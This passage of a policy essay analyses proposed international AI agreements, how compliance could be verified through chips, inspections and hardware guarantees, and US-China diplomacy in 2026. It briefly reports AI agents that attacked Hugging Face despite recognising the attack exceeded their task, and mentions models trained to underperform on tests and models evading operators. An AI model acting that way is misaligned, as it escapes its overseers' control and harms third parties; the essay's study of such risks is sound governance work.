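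If a pilot project went well, chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Private developers would then have to join it or build smaller models. Belfield ranks the partnership above a purely private project and a purely American one on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility. The safety argument is that a project with a clear lead has less reason to cut corners, and that its partners would all want to see the evidence before a risky step.

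The case depends on frontier training becoming too expensive for almost any company. Belfield expected the generation of models due around 2025 to need 10^26 to 10^27 operations, and the next generation to need ten times as many. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models needed fewer than 10^26 therefore poses a problem for the proposal. Belfield accepts that large gains in efficiency would weaken the case for all four institutions.

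The partnership would require its members to pool their efforts but not to limit AI development. Belfield argues that it would frighten rivals less than a national project, because a leader could not easily persuade a dozen partners to join a secret attack. That may be true, but China could still feel threatened by an alliance that bought most of the world's best chips.

### A treaty that halts work on superintelligence

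The strictest proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold, and would ban using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. States would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead.

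States would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, into facilities that the agency monitors. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, which is realistic for training, the largest unmonitored cluster would need about four years to reach the limit:

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second

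10^24 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 1.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 4 years

This safeguard would weaken as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues, who published a later version of the draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cite an estimate that efficiency triples each year. After two years at that rate, the same 16 chips could do in about five months what takes them four years today. Both versions therefore restrict research into better training methods, and the book's version also restricts research into better chips.

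In the book's version, an executive council of 15 states would run the agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no vetoes. The council could order a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, with eight votes, and the host state would have to grant access within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A state could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and it would remain a possible target afterwards.

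Scher and colleagues keep the training limits but give control to a council that initially has two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from two inspectors, one from each country. This arrangement reflects who has power over AI, but because the council must approve challenge inspections by consensus, either country could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues rely partly on each country's own intelligence services to fill that gap.

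Military force is the hardest part to defend. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, any unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. A thousand H100s running at half speed would pass 10^24 operations in 23 days, so a country outside the treaty could expose itself to attack by training a language model that takes less computing than many already in use. The draft makes force a last resort, requires it to be proportionate and normally requires sanctions to be tried first. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a country that never signed the treaty could reasonably deny that training a model is one. Force makes sense only if the training run is more dangerous than a war with the country conducting it, which would be very hard to show if that country had nuclear weapons.

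### The proposals compared

| Agreement | Threshold | Body in charge | If a state breaks the rules | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standards and incident exchange | Usually none | Network of safety institutes | Usually nothing | A state stops taking part |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | National thresholds, about 10^26 | The agency | No penalty of its own | Not specified |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Large quantities of the newest chips | Member states, on the agency's findings | No more advanced chips until it complies | Not specified |
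| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Safety institutes choose it | Network of safety institutes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | None | US government, consulting allies | Not specified | Allies may withdraw |
| Draft treaty (If Anyone Builds It) | Ban above 10^24; reports from 10^22 | Agency with a 15-state council | Loss of hardware, sanctions, sabotage or military force | 12 months' notice, after giving up large clusters |
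| Revised draft (Scher and colleagues) | Ban above 10^24; approval needed from 10^22 | US–China council with vetoes | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Members lift the limits once alignment methods have a record of success |

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

All but the lightest of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. A candidate for UN secretary-general made the same comparison in September 2026, calling for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the differences these works identify between the two technologies make AI harder to control.

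Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, just as they can weigh the uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb. Belfield notes that the chip supply is also more concentrated: many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control body, each have between six and 59. But the number of chips needed for a given capability falls every year, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent to what nuclear safeguards depend on. An "IAEA for AI" that relied on chip counts alone could therefore fail to detect how dangerous the models were, even if its counts were correct.

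The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need so much power. Belfield projected that by 2030 a single run might need five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Smaller AI projects are easier to conceal than nuclear projects, because chips are not radioactive. A data centre's appearance also does not show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

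**Civilian value.** The NPT could offer states nuclear power in exchange for giving up the bomb. AI has far more civilian uses, so access to it is a stronger incentive, but its peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate. Power stations normally run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, so inspectors have a wide gap to monitor. With AI, the same model can fix one company's software and attack another's servers.

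Private companies build frontier AI models, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. A treaty binds states, which must then pass laws to bind companies, and the companies can lobby against both the treaty and the laws. In the 1990s, American drug companies opposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better model, since its inspectors regularly visit private factories. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks it and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as the two strongest precedents for binding rules on AI.

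The release of a model's weights has no counterpart in nuclear material, because weights can be copied. An inspector can notice a theft of plutonium because the owner has less of it afterward, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original untouched and can pass copies to any number of buyers. Controls on chips still limit how many copies someone can run.

The nuclear comparison therefore supports controls on chips and large data centres better than controls on finished models. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because knowing that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also informative. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

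### Power, fairness and time

Critics fear that international control would give too few people too much power. Belfield admits that the allied partnership might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one, and wants Congress and the courts to oversee it. A halt would need other intrusive powers. The If Anyone Builds It draft would let inspectors track the employment and whereabouts of researchers who had worked in banned fields. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its builders could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away or impossible, states would have monitored scientists and restricted their work for little benefit.

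Another objection is that an agreement would entrench today's leaders, as many states without nuclear weapons think the NPT has done. Belfield expects the Secure Chips Agreement to face the same complaint, for example from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips. The reply is that the United States already restricts chip exports, and an agreement would at least set out how countries could regain access. This reply addresses the importers' complaint better than China's, because China objects to the restrictions themselves.

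A halt would apply to the leaders too, and Scher and colleagues accept that it would give up America's lead. The lead would not disappear immediately, because companies could keep running models they had already trained, including those far above the new limit, while nobody else could train equally capable ones. Other states would get access only if the owners agreed. A fairer version would require the owners to sell access to every member on the same terms.

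Negotiations may also take too long. The first START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent talks. If training became three times as efficient each year, a compute threshold proposed at the start of such talks would be nearly 20,000 times too high by the end. Belfield expects these institutions to take "years or decades" to build.

Supporters reply that states can begin with small steps. Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add limits as political support grew. Both versions of their treaty would let the agency's head change a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. In November the UN secretary-general called for a much faster pace, urging countries to establish safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges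 nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Governments could probably agree in that time on common tests and a way to share information about incidents, but the IAEA needed more than a decade to develop its full inspection system.

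## Checking that states keep an agreement

A government that limits its own AI companies will want to know whether its rivals are limiting theirs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines *verification* roughly as the methods that give one party to an agreement more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. These methods don't determine whether the rules themselves are good.

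### What states would want to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checks on declared and undeclared uses of chips. For declared uses, inspectors check that a state used the models, data and code it reported, and that these meet the rules. For undeclared uses, they check that known data centres did only the work that was declared, and that no large data centre is hidden.

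The number and location of chips are the easiest facts to check, at least for new chips, because chips are physical objects made in only a few factories. The size of a training run is harder to check, because counting chips shows only how much training a state could have done.

Inspectors have to test a model to find out what it can do, then confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. The developer will not want to hand over the weights, and the inspectors will not want to reveal their questions in advance. Supervision is even harder to check, because it is continuous and depends partly on people. A record could show whether monitoring software was running, but not whether anyone took its alerts seriously. Such a record would have exposed the gap in OpenAI's hacking tests.

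Limits on research are the hardest to check, since a new training method can begin as an idea in someone's head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes reviewing the code and data used on monitored chips. This could keep a forbidden method out of the largest data centres but not out of a small secret one. Detailed checks on AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

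### Finding chips and data centres

A chip register would start at the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

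Chips can also help confirm their location. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded message, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. More work would probably identify many of the other owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

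Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. One program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and its electricity use doesn't stand out much either.

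Inspectors can see much more inside a building than from outside. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technical methods that are not ready. The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, and would forbid states from spreading their chips over more sites than the agency can monitor. But inspection takes a lot of labour, and inspectors have to know where to go.

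### How large a secret training run would be

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^26 operations. With H100s running at half their top speed of 990 trillion operations a second, a run of that size would take:

10^26 ÷ (990 × 10^12 × 0.5) ≈ 2.0 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.3 million chip-days

A state that wanted to finish the run in 90 days would need about 26,000 chips and 26 megawatts. With 10,000 chips the run would take almost eight months, and with 1,000 chips it would take more than six years. A single site with 26,000 chips is large enough for satellites to find, unless the state has made some effort to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out.

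The state could also divide the run among several sites. If inspectors have a chance *p* of finding each of *k* sites, and the chances are independent, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The chances per site in this table are invented.

| Sites | Chips at each | Chance of finding a given site | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 26 | 1,000 | 10% | 94% |
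| 26 | 1,000 | 2% | 41% |
| 260 | 100 | 0.1% | 23% |

Splitting a run therefore helps the state only if each site becomes much harder to find. Going from one site to 26 makes detection slightly more likely if the chance per site falls to 10%, but much less likely if it falls to 2%. These chances are not independent, because satellites that cannot distinguish a one-megawatt data centre from a hospital may miss all 26. But every additional site needs staff, deliveries and data links, any of which could reveal the project. Training across distant sites is also less proven at the frontier. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, but these are far smaller than frontier models.

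More efficient training makes hidden sites harder to find. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 26,000 chips today would take about 4,300 next year and 720 the year after. By then, the whole project would use less than a megawatt. A treaty that banned runs above 10^24 operations would face this problem from the start, because 260 chips could pass that limit in 90 days. Satellites would do little to help enforce it, so it would depend on the chip register. If the million or so unaccounted-for chips were all as fast as an H100, they would be enough for nearly 40 runs of 10^26 operations at once.

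### Devices, records and witnesses

Inspectors who know about a data centre still have to find out what its chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device that states could add to existing chips. *Network taps* copy the data that chips exchange, and *analog sensors* measure things like power use. Inspectors would compare the data from both with what the state declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records all the traffic into and out of a cluster. The records would be evidence of how the cluster was used, but inspectors would still have to decide whether that use was allowed.

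Inspectors can also check a training run after it has finished. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights and notes which data the model has just learned from. It gives the inspectors a *hash* of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. The inspectors then pick random stretches of the run, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and check whether they get the same weights. To keep the weights secret, they could do this on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

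Repeating a random sample of a training run's stretches takes far less computing than repeating the whole run. If a run has 10,000 stretches and 100 of the records are false, repeating 300 stretches gives about a 95% chance of hitting at least one false record, for 3% of the original computing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses the same principle and does not need chips that both sides trust. If every repeated stretch matches its record, that is strong evidence that the declared run took place as described, but not proof. With only five false records, the same sample would miss all of them about 86% of the time. A match also does not show that the state did no other training.

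Inspectors need *compute accounting* to rule out other training. This compares the work a data centre declared with the work it could have done. In a month, 10,000 H100s at half speed can perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the declared work accounts for 95% of this, about 6.4 × 10^23 operations are missing. That hardly matters if the limit is 10^26 operations, but two months of such gaps could hide a run that exceeds a limit of 10^24. Inspectors would also need a good estimate of how close to full speed the chips could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

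People can report violations that instruments miss. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. The real chance might be far lower, because a government would choose loyal people and could threaten them. Baker and colleagues therefore want whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence to work alongside the technical methods. They also warn that verification can expose secrets and concentrate power, which is a reason to limit it to projects that use thousands of chips.

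### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious technical proposal would build the checking into the chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, call the mechanism a *flexHEG*. It would work as follows:

1. **Sealing.** The manufacturer puts an AI chip, its memory and a second processor, the *guarantee processor*, into a tamper-proof case. All data going into or out of the chip must pass through the guarantee processor.
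2. **Recording.** The guarantee processor counts the chip's operations, notes which data it used, and signs a digital receipt with a secret key.
3. **Adding up.** Each receipt travels with the result it describes. When another chip continues the work, its guarantee processor adds its own count, so the final receipt gives the total for the whole model.
4. **Reporting.** The processors reduce the receipts to a short claim, such as "this model took fewer than 10^26 operations". The other state sees only the claim.
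5. **Responding to tampering.** If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its key and can also disable the chip permanently.
6. **Enforcing rules, if the parties want this.** The guarantee processor refuses work that breaks an agreed set of rules. Several governments would have to sign any change to the rules, and a chip that missed an update, perhaps every three months, would stop working.

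With steps 1 to 5 alone, a state could still break the agreement, but other states would probably notice. Step 6 would prevent some violations, though it would also give whoever controls the updates power over other countries' computing.

Such a device could enforce some rules against loss of control. It could stop a training run at a compute limit, or require tests during training and stop the run if the model scored above a set level. It could also keep a model's weights on sealed chips, so that the model could not copy itself to an ordinary server. That would address self-copying but not an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the agents did their damage through a network connection while their weights stayed at OpenAI. In *Part III* of the study, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest also requiring developers to use a minimum amount of computing power to supervise each model in use. This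 would limit the temptation to save money on monitoring, though the device could not check whether the monitoring was effective.

A flexHEG could not enforce a rule that models must be "safe", because nobody can yet define safety precisely enough for a processor to check. It also could not tell whether a user who asks for flaws in some software wants to fix them or exploit them. It could prove that a test for deception or dangerous abilities took place and what the score was, but Petrie and colleagues call it a very difficult open problem to design tests that still work when a developer has trained its model to underperform.

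States would also need to check the device, since each would suspect the others of building in a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest publishing the design and having inspectors take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a factory slipped in a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, inspectors would have about a 63% chance of examining at least one. Rival blocs could also each supply a guarantee processor, and the chip would work only when the two processors agreed. None of this covers chips without the device, which a country with its own chip factories could start making again.

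### AI agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, proposes AI agents that would carry out their government's instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. If the treaty banned cyberattacks on power grids and a ministry ordered one, the agent would refuse. Other states would then have less need to monitor what the ministry tells its agents to do. Governments might find such monitoring too intrusive to accept.

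The proposal covers agents that states use, not those of private companies. The state that deployed an agent would be responsible for its actions, and the agent would not have to be treated as a legal person. Agents could interpret the treaty under the ordinary international rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the treaty could set special rules and appoint a body to settle disputes.

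A sceptic could object that the proposal replaces one verification problem with another, because other states would have to confirm that a government had trained its agents to follow the treaty and had not replaced them with ordinary ones. A flexHEG might help in a data centre, but Aarne and Petrie admit that it would be very hard to ensure that nobody swapped the chip in a weapon when war broke out. The government could also have human officials do the forbidden task.

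The proposal also assumes that developers can reliably make agents obey a treaty's text. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. If a model is out of control, its training to follow a treaty may have failed too, so the proposal seems more useful for restraining governments that give bad orders than for preventing loss of control. Even then, the treaty would have to be clear, because an agent deciding whether a cyber operation is defensive has only the facts its government gives it.

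### How ready the methods are

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of frontier AI deliberately. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 of them had signed the statement. The table combines Ansari's ratings from April 2026 with later reports on pilot projects.

| Method | State in 2026 | Main weakness |
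|---|---|---|
| Inspection of known sites | Usable now | Needs many inspectors and the host's consent |
| Satellite and energy data | Usable now for large sites | Misses small ones |
| Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Usable now | Nobody knows how well they work against a determined state |
| Chip register and location checks | Possible soon | Chips already sold |
| Network taps and repeated computation | Pilot projects | Little testing against attackers |
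| Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Research | No method yet proven secure and efficient |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Research | Years to develop and install |
| Treaty-following AI | Proposal | Depends on reliable agents and on other checks |

The pilots are small. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a system of network taps and repeated computation that Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo's partner, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies would gain from more spending on verification, but Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* openly lists several essential parts as "not on track", including the security of the servers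 that repeat the computation. Lucid aims to have a complete system tested by attackers within 18 months.

Checks built into chips will take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If chip makers had started in December 2026, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then more countries may be making advanced chips, and a dangerous model may need far fewer of them.

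Aarne and Petrie reply that inspectors need to control only the frontier as it advances, because whoever has the most chips will have the most capable models and can use them to defend against weaker ones. This may work for cyberattacks, where defenders can fix flaws before weaker models find them. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because a model that can evade its operators is still dangerous after someone else builds a better one.

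Checking an agreement signed in 2027 would have to rely mainly on inspections, satellites, witnesses and a new chip register. With these, states could probably check a limit on the largest training runs at known sites, but not a ban that could be broken with a few hundred chips. American and Chinese researchers have begun working on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how to turn shared goals into claims that each country can check, and concludes that practical arrangements still need more research and testing. IFP has proposed that the two governments use their new AI dialogue to prepare verification measures.

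## Whether rival states would agree

Inspection methods are useful only if states want an agreement. Those who doubt that they do usually argue that the United States and China see each other as rivals in a race to build the most capable AI, and that neither wants to slow down first.

### The race argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The first state to build far more capable AI will gain a decisive and lasting advantage.
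2. Restraint slows the state that practises it, so one side's restraint helps the other.
3. Neither side could tell in time that the other was breaking an agreement.
4. So neither will bind itself.

American politicians and companies also use the first two premises to argue against domestic rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and OpenAI's reference to "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In May 2025 the US House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which never took effect. Its supporters said the country would lose the race to China without it.

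The third premise is only partly true, because states could probably verify limits on the largest training runs at known sites, though not a ban that a few hundred chips could break. The conclusion also depends on what each state expects to happen if it wins the race. Suppose each state can either restrain its developers or race. The payoffs in this table are invented. Higher numbers are better, and the American payoff comes first.

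| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China restrains its developers, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

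Now suppose both governments believe that racing could lead to a loss of control, which would cost each of them 10 points no matter whose model caused it. They put the chance at 20% if one side races and 30% if both do. The expected cost is then 2 or 3 points, and subtracting it from the first table gives:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

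Racing is still the best answer to a rival that races, but it is no longer the best answer to one that holds back. This is a *stag hunt*, named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and any of them may run off after a hare. Each state wants to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *x*, it should hold back too when:

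3*x* − 2(1 − *x*) > 2*x* − (1 − *x*), which means *x* > 1/2

Inspections can help by raising *x*. They can also help in the prisoner's dilemma if the other side responds to cheating by racing too. A state that cheats then gets 4 if undetected and 2 if detected, so cheating has a lower expected payoff than complying when the chance of detection is above 50%. This assumes that the other side responds soon enough to cancel the cheater's lead.

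With these payoffs, racing alone is no longer worthwhile for a state if it carries more than a 10% chance of losing control. If a second racer would also raise that chance by more than 20 percentage points, each state should hold back even if the other does not, and neither needs a treaty.

But both governments have to believe in the danger. If the United States believed the first table and China the second, the United States would race whatever China did, and China's best answer would be to race too. The leaders' public positions differ. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi Jinping has said AI must develop under human control. Speeches are weak evidence of belief, though, because a government that merely wanted its rival to slow down would also talk about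 danger.

Aarne and Petrie modelled agreements enforced by their proposed chips and concluded that such agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions. They list all-or-nothing choices and simplistic payoffs among their model's limitations, and the two tables here have the same limitations. Real governments can slow down a little, or restrict one kind of research while racing ahead with another.

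### Whether giving up regulation buys security

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that states are competing and asks whether deregulation would help them win. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would, and argues that this belief rests on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow innovation, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

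He disputes the first assumption by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country that abolishes its safety rules gives up lasting protection for a brief lead. But past gaps may be a poor guide if AI starts to automate AI research. If the first generation of models took 12 months to develop and each later one took half as long as the one before, a country that began six months behind would be three generations behind after 22.5 months. Someone who expects this will value even a short lead highly, although research moving that fast would also be much harder for people to supervise.

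On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. Much of the research he relies on is about environmental regulation, which one review found generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is reasonable evidence that a country would not lose its lead by requiring audits and incident reports. It has little bearing on a capability ceiling or a pause, because those are meant to cause delay.

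In reply to the third assumption, Abiri argues that in the near term a country without safeguards is more exposed to cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. Later, unregulated models could help small groups make biological weapons. In the long run, states racing to build AI as capable as people would deploy systems they could not control. The first two dangers can come from a country's own companies, so a government has reason to regulate those companies even if its rival does nothing.

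Abiri's argument therefore works well for inexpensive safeguards, but the race argument remains a serious objection to rules that deliberately slow development. He also observes that deregulation suits technology companies and politicians who want a simple story. That may explain why deregulation is popular, but it does not show that it is wrong.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States that cannot agree to hold back might still deter each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival bidding for dominance through AI would sabotage the project. It might begin by spying on the project and secretly spoiling training runs, then move to overt cyberattacks on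 data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that AI powers are already in a similar position, since large data centres are easy to damage. They want states to make this position more stable, for example by stating in advance how they would escalate and building data centres far from cities.

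In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. If sabotage succeeded half the time and left the racer with 1 point instead of 4, racing alone would be worth 2.5 points on average, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Neither side would have to trust the other or let in its inspectors, which is the proposal's main attraction.

Critics object that nobody knows what would count as a bid for dominance. A dangerous AI project, unlike a missile launch, may look just like an ordinary one until it succeeds, and the decisive step could be a new training method that needs few chips. A state could therefore strike too late, or strike a harmless project. If two states each had a 5% chance per year of striking a harmless project, the chance of at least one such strike within ten years would be about 64%.

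The other main objection is that MAIM risks escalation. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike first, at a country that may have attacked nobody. If that country has nuclear weapons, the threat to bomb its data centres is either hard to believe or extremely dangerous. Covert sabotage is more believable, but it gives states a reason to hide and disperse their projects, which would make any later agreement harder to check. An attack that damaged a laboratory's monitoring before it stopped the chips could even cause the loss of control it was meant to prevent.

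Deterrence seems more promising as support for an agreement than as a substitute for one. Aarne and Petrie, for example, assume that states could deter tampering with their chips by threatening to retaliate if they detect it. With an agreed limit on training, both sides would also know which act would bring a response. But deterrence, with or without an agreement, would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a routine test rather than a bid for dominance.

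### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, but they have published no limit on what either may build. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks.

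Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards each government published its own list of results, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their passages on AI, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. Both announce a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another session in or by November, and a channel for the governments to contact each other about AI incidents.

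The lists do not match completely. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House as saying that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. Berkowitz also notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Without an agreed definition of a serious incident, an American official who learned that an AI agent had broken into a Chinese hospital's computers would have to decide alone whether to use the channel. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so it was not yet in place in September.

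US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the United States and China had launched the AI dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account doesn't record that Trump agreed or mention military uses of AI.

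The best-known result of that meeting comes from a CNBC interview the next day, in which Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". Under the narrower version, a general could approve a campaign and let an AI system choose every target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

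| Undertaking | Where it appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' published lists, September | Any duty beyond meeting |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' published lists, September | Which incidents count, and what each side must disclose |
| Memorandum on military crises | China's published list, September | The memorandum itself |
| Joint prevention of AI misuse | Chinese foreign minister's statement to the press, September | What counts as misuse |
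| AI under human control | China's account of what Xi said, November | An American commitment |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview, November | A written text |

Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) contains the foreign minister's statement. None of the published items is a signed agreement on AI between the two governments. Wu reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that analysts still considered the September steps important because working groups can stop problems from escalating.

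These steps are weak evidence of which of the two payoff tables the governments believe. A telephone line has almost no downside, so even states in a prisoner's dilemma would install one. A step that would put a state that intends to cheat at a disadvantage, such as letting foreign inspectors into a data centre, would be better evidence.

The steps that have required sacrifice so far have been competitive. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to test the improved relations between the countries. According to Asia Times (2026), the consensus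 in China is that such restrictions only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Self-sufficiency would weaken a bargain like Belfield's over chips.

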